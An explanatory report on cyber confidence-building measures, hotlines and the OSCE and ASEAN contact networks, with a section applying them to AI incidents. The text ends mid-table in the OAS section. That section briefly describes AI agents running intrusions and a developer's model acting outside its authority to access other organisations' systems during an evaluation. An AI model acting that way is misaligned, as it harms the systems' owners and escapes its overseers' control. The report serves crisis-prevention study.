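# Cyber confidence-building measures, hotlines and crisis communication for incidents involving AI

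## What cyber confidence-building measures and hotlines are for

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to make their conduct more predictable to each other and so lower the risk of conflict by mistake. The hotline, one of the best known, is a permanent line between named offices of two governments for messages in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the classic examples of these measures between 1963 and 1987, with missiles and warships in mind. Governments began adapting them to computer networks in the 2010s, and by 2023 people were also discussing them for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted, lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing among the possibilities.

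An invented case shows the problem these measures address. Two states have troops facing each other across a shared border. An engineer at a power company in one of them finds unfamiliar code on the computers that control its substations. The code has been there for months, does nothing visible, and sends short messages to a rented server in a third country. The government has a few hours to decide whether to put its forces on alert.

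The code may be a spy's tool for learning how the grid works. It may be pre-positioning, hidden access that another state gains in peacetime so that it could disrupt the grid later. A criminal gang may have planted it to demand a ransom, or a foreign government may be using it to steal trade secrets, such as turbine designs, to benefit its country's companies (commercial cyber espionage). Or it may be a testing tool that spread to the network by accident. These possibilities can look much alike to the engineer, but they call for very different responses.

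### Why an intrusion is easy to misread

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) gave this problem its name. It is a version of the older security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself and its neighbour arms in response because it cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. This can lead to escalation, an increase in a conflict's severity or scope that neither side may have intended.

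In his essay of the same title for the Council on Foreign Relations, Buchanan explains that a state that wants to be able to cut a rival's power at a chosen moment has to get into the target system well in advance, map it, and tailor its code to it. So even a state that is only planning for a contingency has a reason to break in during peacetime, and a victim that finds the intrusion cannot tell whether it is contingency planning or the start of an attack.

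States also break into other states' networks for defensive reasons. The US National Security Agency once broke into the computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions, and learned about their past victims, intended targets and tools. This was good defence from the US point of view, but in an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered how China would have interpreted the intrusion if it had discovered it.

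Even a victim who correctly concludes that an intruder is only watching cannot rule out a later attack, because access gained for one purpose can be used for another. The attacks that wiped data at Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

According to Buchanan, the victim's judgement depends on how far it trusts the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how threatening it considers intrusions in general. None of these factors can be read from the code. In a military stand-off trust is low, and the network in the example is the power grid, so the victim is most inclined to assume the worst when acting on that assumption would do the most damage.

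All this assumes that the victim knows which state is responsible. Attribution, deciding who carried out a cyber operation and on whose behalf, takes time, and intruders try to slow it down. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study by the think tank interface, lists false-flag operations, in which one actor poses as another, among the reasons cyber incidents are easily misunderstood. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a legal study of how international law applies to cyber operations, holds that an operation's origin in government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that state, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out.

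Proxies make it even harder to tell whether a state is behind an attack. *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of scholarly responses to Buchanan's book, gives the example of Chinese hackers who worked for the army from nine to five and for themselves in the evening. Nina Kollars, one of the reviewers, adds the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospital systems. Investigators traced it to a group with North Korean ties, but how far the state directed it remained unclear. She also cites the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras and DVD players. In October 2016 it produced what was then the largest denial-of-service attack on record and disrupted thousands of companies. The journalist Brian Krebs traced its origins to a turf war over customers who play Minecraft.

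Jon Lindsay, another reviewer in Nye and colleagues, doubts that these dynamics lead to war very readily. States hit by disruptive attacks had mostly done nothing, imposed sanctions or retaliated quietly. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider ran with American officials and officers, players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because they seemed less effective than conventional force. Kollars suggests that uncertainty about who carried out an attack may also restrain the victim. These are good reasons not to treat every intrusion as a near miss, but they carry less weight in a case like the power company's. Most of the record comes from outside acute crises, and Lindsay himself notes that Buchanan's worst dynamics may appear only when vital systems are involved during an unstable crisis. The case for a channel rests on that rare combination,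 so it holds even if cyber incidents seldom cause wars.

### Measures, arms control and norms

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise's *Overview Of Existing Confidence Building Measures As Applied To Cyberspace* (2020) compares confidence-building measures to pressure valves. It sorts the sixteen measures of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) into "posturing", "communication" and "preparedness", which roughly mean transparency, communication and cooperation.

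Transparency measures are taken before any incident. A state publishes its cyber strategy, or a list of the infrastructure it considers critical, so that others can interpret its behaviour and know what it would take most seriously. Communication measures give officials someone to ask. The basic measure is a directory of points of contact, the offices or people that states name to receive messages about cyber incidents. Directories become outdated as people change jobs, so those who maintain them run communications checks (the UN calls them ping tests), sending test messages to see who answers and how fast. Cooperation measures provide practical help, such as joint exercises, assistance with investigations and exchanges between computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which handle security incidents for a country or organisation.

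A government that finds an intruder's code in its electricity substations may suspect a neighbouring state. With transparency measures in place, it would have told the neighbour beforehand that the grid was off limits. Communication measures let it ask the neighbour about the code that same night, and cooperation might get the rented server used in the intrusion switched off.

Arms control limits what states may have, but confidence-building measures (CBMs) do not. The Federation of American Scientists notes, for example, that the 1972 agreement on naval incidents did not directly affect either side's force size, weaponry or structure. The distinction has little to do with legal form, since the 1972 agreement was a signed text with detailed rules. People have not always drawn it strictly either. Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, described the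 1963 hotline as a limited but practical step in arms control and disarmament. The distinction matters a good deal for cyber operations. If the same software can be used for spying and sabotage, inspectors would struggle to say what counts as a weapon, but two governments can agree to answer each other's messages without settling that question.

Norms of conduct are shared expectations about what states should and should not do, for instance that they should not damage each other's power grids in peacetime. A CBM gives a state that may have been harmed a way to find out whether another state broke a norm, which would give it grounds for complaint. Norms and CBMs can also support each other, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise suggests that CBMs can make norms easier to establish where states still disagree about the law.

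### The Cold War models

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline because ordinary diplomatic messages had proved too slow during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, retells the Soviet ambassador's recollection that his embassy handed its telegrams to a messenger and could only pray he would not stop to chat with a girl. The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), signed in Geneva on 20 June, provides for an emergency link and obliges each side to keep it running and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link carried text by wire, with a radio circuit as backup, and each side wrote in its own language. Leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and again over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

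The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships had been bumping each other, and aircraft had been making threatening passes. Among other things, the agreement barred crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and required them to use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also had the two sides share information about incidents through the naval attachés in their capitals and send delegations to meet every year to review them.

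The annual meetings continued through some very bad years. In April 1980, a few months after Soviet forces entered Afghanistan, the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days around one ship, the USS Harlan County, and two more incidents followed. The US Navy's leadership considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the naval historian Winkler (2022) writes that a legal adviser objected because the review was the very place to seek redress for violations, and that the delegation went but declined the lavish hospitality. The navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, though he was praising his own service's arrangement.

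The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers on 15 September 1987. Reagan said that day that they were the first new direct channel between Washington and Moscow since the hotline (Reagan Library, 1987). Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted centres that would keep a 24-hour watch and help to manage crises, but the two governments settled for less. According to the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (1987), the centres link the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry for notifications that other agreements require, such as those of missile launches, and have no crisis-management role.

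The US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have carried an urgent message in a crisis at least once. On 11 September 2001, American forces went on high alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent word through the centres that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), who recount the episode in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, concede that there is little public evidence that the centres prevented any escalation. It is plausible that the message got through because the line was in constant use. Staff test it every two hours, and the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START treaty alone.

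### Who talks to whom

In a cyber crisis, states can talk at three levels: leaders, diplomats and security officials, and technical teams. These differ in speed and in what the people at each level can know or promise.

Leaders can explain what their country intends, and only they can credibly say that an alert is not aimed at the other side or order their own agencies out of a foreign network. But they are poorly placed to discuss what a piece of code does, and may not know that one of their agencies planted it. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written before Washington and Beijing agreed to such a channel in September 2026, the researchers Karson and Koh complain that the existing general-purpose lines lack people with the expertise to judge what an AI incident means.

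Diplomats and security officials can ask a formal question and get an answer that commits a government. They can also ask for help, warn of consequences and decide whether the matter should go to leaders. The OSCE (2020) envisions its national contact points working this way, requesting information over a secure network with ready-made templates.

Technical teams are often in the best position to work out what happened and how to stop it. The CERT in the third country might get the power company's mysterious server disconnected the same night, and might recognise the code from another victim, but it can rarely tell who ordered the code to be installed.

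A message can also get lost within the government that receives it. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket after notifying the Russian foreign ministry. The notice never reached the crews of the early-warning system, who took the rocket for a possible attack, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people, though one can't be sure. The useful measure of a channel is therefore its channel delay, the time from the start of an incident to a usable answer from the other side. Much of that delay may come from officials looking for the colleague who knows the answer.

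### Four kinds of AI incident

For these channels, an AI incident is an event with cross-border security effects in which an AI system carried out, caused or misreported the harmful act. Karson and Koh use a narrower definition, limited to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The wider definition used here covers four situations, and whoever answers the call would face quite different questions in each.

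AI agents are AI systems that take a series of actions on computers with little human direction. In a state operation run by agents, a military or intelligence service sets the goal and the agents carry out the intrusion. Buchanan's dilemma still applies, though fewer people are involved. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* separates the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and stresses that answering one does not settle the others. If one country's army ran an agent built in another country, the technical evidence would point to the wrong country. The accused state can use a channel to deny responsibility, but the recipient has good reason to doubt the denial. Karson and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial, state-attributed operations from their proposed channel.

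Confidence-building measures and hotlines are more promising in cases of criminal use, because the government whose territory or companies the criminals exploit may also want them stopped. That government can say that it did not carry out the attack and support its denial with police help. In 2013 a UN expert group recommended law-enforcement cooperation to reduce incidents that a victim might otherwise mistake for hostile acts by a state. The long-standing problem of proxies remains where the criminals have ties to officials.

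A developer's own model may also act outside its authority, accessing other people's systems during a test or in ordinary use without being told to. The victim sees an attack when the developer may have seen only an odd log entry, or nothing yet. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) identifies this gap as the problem, citing the 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by an agent from an OpenAI evaluation. A government contacted through a hotline may therefore honestly not know what happened, and it cannot give a usable answer until the company has told it something.

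A notification threshold is the agreed test of when an incident is serious enough that one state should tell another. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes that a developer's loss of control over a model should trigger international coordination immediately, even if no one has confirmed harm. Waiting for proof of harm would delay a warning past the time when it is most useful.

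When AI produces false intelligence, there may have been no intrusion at all. A system that analyses network logs or satellite images may report an attack that is not happening, or somebody may use AI to forge evidence of one. The nearest precedent, which did not involve AI, came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missile launches and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the alarm up. No notification threshold would have helped Petrov, because nothing had happened on the American side for anyone to report. In such cases, the side that receives the alarming report must make the call and be willing to reveal what it thinks it has seen.

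## The OSCE's sixteen measures

A European government can use the OSCE to ask a rival about an alarming cyber intrusion. The organisation's 57 participating states include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. In December 2013 they became the first members of a regional organisation to agree on CBMs for cyberspace, adopting eleven measures, and they added five more in March 2016. The measures provide a directory of contacts, a protected message network and a procedure for victims to consult the state they suspect. States have rehearsed that procedure, but no victim is known to have used it in a real incident.

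The OSCE took up cyber confidence-building measures at the request of the United States, according to Grigsby's 2016 commentary *OSCE Agrees to New Confidence Building Measures*. In April 2012 its Permanent Council, which decides by consensus, set up a working group to draft them. In *Building Cyber Confidence Between Adversaries* (2017), the transcript of a U.S. Helsinki Commission briefing, Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment recounts that Russia had proposed a treaty with the United States in the late 1990s, but the United States objected and promoted voluntary norms instead. Naming contacts and exchanging policy papers did not require either country to change its position.

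The Council adopted the first eleven measures, mostly about transparency, in Decision 1106 on 3 December 2013. It added five cooperative measures in Decision 1202 on 10 March 2016, after Russia had annexed Crimea and war had begun in eastern Ukraine. The OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016), the official journal of that session, lists the cyber decision first and "ongoing aggression against Ukraine" later. Russia's delegation said the agreement confirmed that consensus was possible "regardless of the political situation", and Ukraine aligned itself with an EU statement welcoming the measures. Russia also stressed that the measures were voluntary and that states had the key role in protecting infrastructure. The United States repeated its view that companies and civil society should also have a say in governing the internet.

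### What the states agreed to do

The table groups the sixteen measures by function. The last column shows how widely states had put each one into practice, according to interface's December 2025 study of several regional organisations.

| Function | Measure | What states agreed to do | Uptake according to interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | CBM 1 | Give their views on cyber threats | Limited |
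| | CBM 4 | Report what they do to keep the internet open and secure | Limited |
| | CBM 7 | Share their strategies, policies and organisation charts | Wide |
| | CBM 9 | List their national cyber terms with definitions | Wide for the list; states dropped the plan for a common glossary |
| Crisis communication | CBM 3 | Hold consultations to reduce the risk of misperception | Wide, through exercises |
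| | CBM 8 | Name points of contact | Wide |
| | CBM 10 | Exchange views over OSCE platforms, including its Communications Network | Wide |
| | CBM 13 | Train officials in using protected channels | Wide |
| Regular exchange | CBM 5 | Use the OSCE for dialogue and sharing good practice | Wide |
| | CBM 11 | Meet at expert level at least three times a year | Wide |
| | CBM 12 | Hold workshops and regional exchanges | Limited |
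| Readiness and cooperation | CBM 2 | Help national cyber bodies to cooperate | Too little data |
| | CBM 6 | Have laws that allow police and others to share information quickly | Wide |
| | CBM 14 | Promote partnerships with companies | Wide, often for other reasons |
| | CBM 15 | Cooperate on protecting critical infrastructure | Wide, often for other reasons |
| | CBM 16 | Encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities | Limited |

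The measures are political commitments without legal force, and nearly all of them contain the word "voluntary" or "voluntarily". Under CBM 1, each state decides how much information to provide in its threat assessments. The exceptions are mostly procedural, such as the commitments that states "will nominate a contact point" and that their experts will meet three times a year. Hitchens and Gallagher (2018), in *Building Confidence in the Cybersphere*, nevertheless find the OSCE's wording more directive than the UN's. In 2013 a UN expert group recommended only that states "should consider exchanging information on national points of contact".

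Exchanging strategy papers matters because states have little else to go on. Jaisha Wray of the State Department told the U.S. Helsinki Commission that cyber operations offer few external signs, so a state gets no real tactical warning of an incident. By 2019 the states had posted more than 200 documents on POLIS, an OSCE platform, though the think tank interface reports that they have used it somewhat less in recent years.

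The glossary shows how far this kind of transparency goes. Serbia led the work, and a team of students searched the documents on POLIS for national definitions. The public version now has more than 2,000 terms. States had meant to agree on common definitions eventually, but gave up because the vocabulary is political. Russia, for instance, prefers "information security", a broader term that also covers the content people read. The OSCE's phrase, "cyber/ICT security", is a compromise that let the talks proceed.

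### From suspicion to consultation

Suppose the power company with unexplained code in its substations is in one OSCE state, whose government suspects another. Officials would first look up the other state's contacts, which CBM 8 requires every state to name. These are typically technical staff in a CERT and policy officials in the foreign ministry. States are supposed to check their entries every year and report changes within thirty days, so an entry can be out of date for up to a month even if the state meets the deadline.

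The officials could then write to each other over the OSCE Communications Network, a computer system linking the states' capitals, which governments already used for military information. States approved it for cyber matters in 2017. Under CBM 13 they drew up nine message templates for purposes such as reporting an incident, requesting information, expressing concern and seeking consultations. Most states now have a connection. Grigsby thought the communication mechanism was the only one of the five measures from 2016 with a tangible security benefit, because most OSCE states could not realistically keep separate hotlines to all the others. But the network would be of little use if it was under attack.

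CBM 3 covers consultations. The victim can ask the other state for an explanation, for an end to the activity, or for help, without making a public accusation that might reveal how it traced the intrusion. The two sides might also manage the public response together. Radicevic (2018), in *Promoting Cyber Stability between States*, describes the contacts, the protected channel and the consultations as a triangle that determines who triggers which mechanism, how and when. Radicevic writes that the first few hours of an incident matter most and are also when confusion and misattribution are most likely.

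The recipient does not have to do any of this. CBM 3 says only that states will "on a voluntary basis and at the appropriate level hold consultations". It sets no deadline for a reply, does not require a state to investigate or stop an operation, and includes no penalty for silence. If the suspected government did plant the code, it can deny it or say nothing, so the procedure is much more useful when that government is innocent.

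CBM 15 encourages states to classify incidents by scale and seriousness, and to tell each other which infrastructure they consider critical. interface counts 35 states that have a national severity scale or are developing one, although EU law accounts for many of these. Such scales could help officials explain in a crisis how seriously they take an incident. But each state draws up its own scale, and none has to inform the others when an incident reaches a given level, so the scales do not set a notification threshold. The lists of critical infrastructure also vary a good deal, and Grigsby points out that the American one includes cinemas.

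CBM 16 concerns flaws in software before anyone has exploited them. Under it, states encourage people who find a flaw to report it responsibly, and share remedies with each other and with industry. When states exchange such information directly, they should use protected channels, including the contacts named under CBM 8. Few states have a national policy for this. Intelligence services also have a reason to keep some flaws for their own use, which can cause serious harm if the tools that exploit them are stolen. Hitchens and Gallagher note that the WannaCry ransomware was based on tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. For ordinary vulnerabilities, Grigsby considers the existing network of technical response teams a better channel.

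### Drills, meetings and real messages

In 2015, about 60 per cent of OSCE states had named a contact. By October 2023, when the OSCE published a booklet on the first ten years of the measures, 56 of the 57 had done so. The booklet also reports that 98 per cent of states had implemented at least one of the sixteen measures, but a state could qualify just by naming a contact.

The OSCE Secretariat in Vienna held its first communications check in November 2016 and now runs two a year. In the simplest version, contacts have 24 hours to confirm that their details are correct. In harder versions, they have 48 hours to work through an invented cross-border incident, using the message templates and sometimes consulting colleagues in other states. The Secretariat gives governments anonymised figures on participation and response times. The think tank interface describes the response rate as good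 overall, but the rate is not public, and governments cannot tell from anonymised results whether a particular rival tends to answer.

The contacts have also met in person since 2019, on the theory that officials are more likely to phone someone they know. In June 2024 the annual meeting drew 86 contacts from 51 states, and Szilvia Tóth, the OSCE cyber security officer, called the network "a living community" rather than a phone book. According to the OSCE, attendance then fell to 69 experts from 41 states in June 2025 and 63 people from 41 states in June 2026. Almost every state has listed a contact, but more than a quarter were absent at each of the last two meetings.

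Since 2018 states have also been able to "adopt" a measure, which means working out how to put it into practice and encouraging other states to follow. The United States adopted the measure on protected channels, and Canada and Kazakhstan share the one on an open and secure internet. In 2023 the OSCE counted 23 states that had adopted nine measures between them, and interface later identified 26 adopters across eleven measures. Much of the progress on crisis communication has come through adoption. The OSCE's older crisis procedures were designed for conventional military activities and were hard to apply to cyber incidents. Germany and Switzerland, which adopted CBM 3, prioritized it as a core measure. They wrote a procedure for requesting information and consultations, which the states tested in table-top exercises in 2024 and 2025.

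CBM 3 had still not been applied in a real case by December 2025, according to interface, which rates it "widely implemented" because of the exercises. A discreet consultation might leave no public trace, so this does not quite prove that none has happened. But interface interviewed experts as well as reading documents, and governments that have used other parts of the system have readily said so. In 2020 the OSCE was still using a hypothetical incident to illustrate the use of contacts and templates.

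States have, by contrast, sent real messages through the contact network. Kazakhstan used it to request information from another state during an incident. The Czech Republic used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn others of malicious activity against hospitals. Germany has shared information about major incidents, including a 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, which runs computer systems for local governments. The Secretariat does not track how states use the directory, so these examples come from the states' own accounts, and there may be more. Two of the three examples are warnings to everyone, which require much less of recipients than a question about their own conduct.

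### The attacks on Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the first eleven measures when intruders took remote control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015 and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour on 17 December 2016, eight days after the OSCE's foreign ministers endorsed all sixteen. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

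The OSCE's crisis channel barely existed when Ukraine's power grid was attacked. At the time of the first attack, about two in five OSCE states had not named a contact, and nobody had tested the directory. By the second, states had still not approved the Communications Network for cyber messages. The Permanent Council adopted the five cooperative measures eleven weeks after the first blackout. The American delegation's statement that day mentioned power grids as an example of infrastructure at risk, but the American, Russian and EU delegations did not mention the attack on Ukraine's grid.

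A better channel would probably not have changed much. CBMs are meant to prevent accidental escalation, as Maurer stressed to the U.S. Helsinki Commission. The attacks on the grid were deliberate and came in the middle of a war, so Ukraine had no misunderstanding to clear up and Russia had no reason to answer honestly.

NotPetya is a fairer test, because it spread far beyond its apparent target. On 27 June 2017, attackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release software that destroyed data while posing as ransomware. It hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Other governments needed to know who was behind the software and whether their own companies were targets, and the OSCE's consultations are meant for such questions. But a useful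 answer would have required Russia to admit that it had launched the attack.

In February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, Britain, the United States and other victims' governments publicly blamed the Russian military. Critics of the UN's voluntary norms had complained that the norms mattered little and that states had never agreed on what "critical infrastructure" or "proxies" meant. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) treats the announcements as a partial answer to these complaints. Public blame can support a norm after the event, but here it came far too late to prevent any misreading in the first days.

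On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian armed forces used the network, as did customers across Europe, and a German manufacturer lost remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines. The invasion soon made the attack's purpose in Ukraine clear, but Germany could still reasonably have asked whether the turbines were a target or a side effect. There is no sign that it asked Moscow through the OSCE. In May, the EU, Britain and the United States publicly held Russia responsible.

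That same month Germany began to share information on major incidents more actively through the OSCE contacts, citing "heightened geopolitical tensions in the OSCE area". Under a project on CBMs 3 and 15 that France and Germany fund, the Secretariat has helped Ukraine, Moldova and Uzbekistan develop severity scales, and the OSCE has run a workshop and table-top exercise for Ukrainian officials. The measures have therefore been of some use in warning other states and preparing Ukraine, but they have not worked as a channel for communication between Russia and Ukraine.

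### What remains in wartime

Hitchens and Gallagher wrote in 2018 that vague language, national security concerns, privacy and the complicated relations between governments and companies had crippled implementation. They saw the greatest weakness as states' reluctance to share information on threats early and to help with investigations, including identifying perpetrators. The states have since cleared up much of the vagueness, and an official with a question now has a named contact, a network and a template for asking it. But templates cannot make a state willing to answer, and a victim needs that willingness most from a state it suspects.

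The measures are also constrained by the need for consensus. Consensus gave them their value at first, because Russia and the United States had both agreed to every word, but it also lets any one state block an addition. In 2017 the states decided to focus on the existing measures and adopt no more for the time being, and the list has not grown since. The war has made matters worse. At the UN in 2022, a Danish representative said of Russia's invasion that trust takes "years to build, but only seconds to break". Other areas of OSCE work are blocked, and police cooperation, on which CBM 6 relies, has suffered. Europol, for example, has suspended its agreement with Russia.

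Defenders of the measures reply that contact between officials matters most when trust is low. Frank-Walter Steinmeier made this case as German foreign minister and chair of the OSCE, saying that the organisation could build confidence "particularly during times of great tension" (OSCE 2016). Cyber security is one of the fields in which OSCE cooperation has continued to some extent since 2022, and the Secretariat has arranged visits between contacts from states that are not political allies. The OSCE's reports on the annual meetings give the number of states but don't name them, so it is hard to judge how much contact remains between Russians and Ukrainians. The defence is more convincing for rivals who are not at war with each other, such as Greece and Turkey, because they have more reason to believe a denial and more to lose from a mistake.

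The work continued at a modest pace in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the OSCE published a handbook on classifying incidents and held its annual cyber conference in Helsinki, a three-day meeting of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups, according to DevelopmentAid's *OSCE holds cybersecurity conference in Helsinki*. The OSCE (2026) reports that a workshop in Chișinău in May 2026 brought together 25 people from eight states, including Ukraine, to discuss partnerships with companies and the protection of infrastructure. The contacts' meeting in Vienna that June covered the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security and how to make better use of the Communications Network. The United States was not among the listed funders of the 2025 meeting but was listed again in 2026.

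None of the sixteen measures mentions AI, and neither does the OSCE report on the June 2026 meeting, though Leila Rais, representing the Swiss chair, spoke of the need to anticipate "rapid technological change". The gap may not matter much legally, because the measures cover risks from information and communication technologies in general. A state could already use CBM 3 to ask about an intrusion by an AI agent. The practical difficulty is speed, because contacts have 24 hours to answer even the easiest message from the Secretariat, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. States could start by running a communications check with an AI incident as the scenario and a deadline of an hour or two, to find out how many contacts answer. They would not need a seventeenth measure to do this.

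## Measures in Southeast Asia, the Americas and Africa

Governments in Asia, the Americas and West Africa have followed the OSCE in setting up directories of contacts. A directory's usefulness depends a good deal on who belongs. The Asian directory is open to China, Russia, the United States and North Korea, so a victim could in principle use it to question the state it suspects, but there is no record of anyone doing so. In the Americas, the best-known case involved a criminal gang from outside the region, and the victim mainly needed help. The African Union has no directory for the whole continent, though twelve West African states recently named contacts.

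### The ASEAN Regional Forum

The ASEAN Regional Forum, founded in 1994, brings the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) together with sixteen outside participants, including the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Japan, both Koreas and the EU. The Forum's foreign ministers called for cyber confidence-building measures in July 2012 and asked for a plan "focused on practical cooperation". The ASEAN Regional Forum (2015) adopted that plan in Kuala Lumpur on 6 August 2015.

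The work plan lists possible activities, not fixed commitments like the OSCE's. According to interface, each activity needs at least one sponsor from ASEAN and one from outside, who write a concept paper. The paper goes to a study group and to a regular meeting on the security of information and communication technologies (ICTs). It then needs approval from a support group on confidence-building, from senior officials and finally from the foreign ministers. They all decide by consensus. The ASEAN Regional Forum (2018) held the first of the ICT security meetings in Kuala Lumpur in April 2018, with Malaysia, Singapore and Japan as chairs.

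That year states put forward five measures. Malaysia and Australia proposed the directory. Japan and the Philippines proposed exchanging laws and strategies, while Singapore and the EU drafted a procedure for consultations over attacks on critical infrastructure. China proposed cooperation on emergency responses, and Singapore suggested a workshop on writing national strategies. Only the directory has become permanent. Nearly everything else has been one-off workshops, one or two a year.

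About half the participants had named contacts by 2020, and twenty had by 2024. A state can list diplomats, technical staff, police or security officials, with their languages and hours. Callers should contact the senior officials only when an incident matters for regional security. The sponsors update and recirculate the directory, a digital file, at the study group's two meetings a year, so an entry may be wrong for months. Malaysia and Australia also run communications checks from time to time. The contacts first met as a group in 2024, when the forum announced that future checks would include the senior officials.

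The consultation procedure that Singapore and the EU drafted comes closest to what a victim would need in a crisis. A state that suspects another participant of attacking its infrastructure notifies that participant's contact, without assigning blame. The recipient should acknowledge the message, ideally within 48 hours, and estimate when it can reply. The two sides may then consult, with a mediator if they want one, and can take an unresolved case to the UN Security Council. The procedure is voluntary, and as of December 2025 interface had found no record of its use.

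Singapore has since had a case that seems to fit the procedure. In July 2025 K. Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, announced that a group known as UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. The security company Mandiant had linked the group to China. Shanmugam did not name a country, and the Chinese embassy protested at press reports that linked the group to China. The procedure would have allowed Singapore to ask Beijing about the attack privately. Singapore may have done so through its own diplomats instead, or it may have expected only a denial.

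The forum's membership is the main reason to keep it. India, Pakistan and both Koreas belong, and few other security bodies include North Korea. China's 2018 concept paper cited the WannaCry ransomware, which had infected more than 200,000 systems in 156 countries, to show why states should cooperate on emergencies. A government that suspected North Korea of a similar attack today could question Pyongyang through the directory, if North Korea has named a contact.

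The same membership makes the forum slow. Members disagree even about vocabulary. In 2020 Russia proposed a dictionary of basic terms, with China's support, but Australia and the United States preferred to exchange national definitions, and by 2024 the forum had progressed only to a survey. Participants have blocked many workshops, mostly because of geopolitical tensions. The pandemic and then the travel restrictions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine reduced the number of in-person meetings. The forum has no dedicated cyber security staff, so progress depends on the effort of a few sponsors.

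Southeast Asian governments also have other forums for discussing cyber policy. ASEAN, whose cybersecurity strategy runs to 2030, now holds separate cyber policy dialogues with the United States, China, Russia, India and Australia (ASEAN, 2026).

### The ASEAN Regional CERT

The ASEAN Regional CERT is run by and for the ASEAN states. It grew out of a 2019 feasibility study by MITRE, an American research organisation. Under the draft of ASEAN's previous strategy, the new body was not to "take over or impinge on" the work of national CERTs. Its functions are to coordinate and share information among them, keep a network of expert contacts and run exercises.

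Singapore opened the ASEAN Regional CERT's physical facility in October 2024 and has committed up to US$10.1 million over ten years, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Regional CERT Launched Singapore*. That is at most about US$1 million a year, which pays for a meeting place and an information system more than for a large response team. A task force of member states guides the work. The role of coordinator rotates, and Malaysia held it first.

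The CERT's system for sharing threat information went into service in May 2025, and responders first used it in an exercise that October. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTS From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time* (2025) lists 36 participants from Timor-Leste, the ten states then in ASEAN, and five partners, including China and India. They worked through attacks on devices that connect internal networks to the internet, and a fictional incident affecting critical systems in several countries.

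Thailand and Cambodia both sent responders, three months after their armies fought on their border and hacktivists on each side attacked the other's government websites. The conflict was about as hard a test of technical contacts as the region could offer, and the contacts at least continued. There is no public sign that either government used the regional CERT to ask the other about the attacks.

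The CERT might not have been the right place to ask about a neighbour's military intentions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks the CERT could be vital in a cross-border cyber crisis but points out that it is strictly civilian and belongs under ASEAN's digital ministers. Its staff could help eleven countries trace the same malicious code without learning anything about those intentions.

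ASEAN has so far worked on AI mostly through companies. At the cyber ministers' conference in October 2025, Teo (2025), in *Opening remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at ASEAN Ministerial Conference*, announced a partnership with Microsoft on AI. The new ASEAN strategy includes AI in its survey of the region's cyber landscape. Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*, reports that at a closed-door meeting during Singapore's annual cyber conference in October 2026, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to be more transparent and to report faster when someone uses AI systems to carry out attacks.

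The governments had good reason to go to the developers, who may be the first to see that someone is misusing a model. But the Regional Forum's directory has entries for diplomats, technical teams, police and security officials, and none for companies. A developer would still have to warn one government, which would then have to tell the others.

### The Organization of American States

In 2017 the counter-terrorism committee of the Organization of American States (OAS) set up a working group on cooperation and confidence-building in cyberspace. Members have since agreed on eleven measures in three rounds. The table shows their uptake as of December 2025.

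| Year | Measure | What states agreed to do | Uptake according to interface |
|---|---|---|---|
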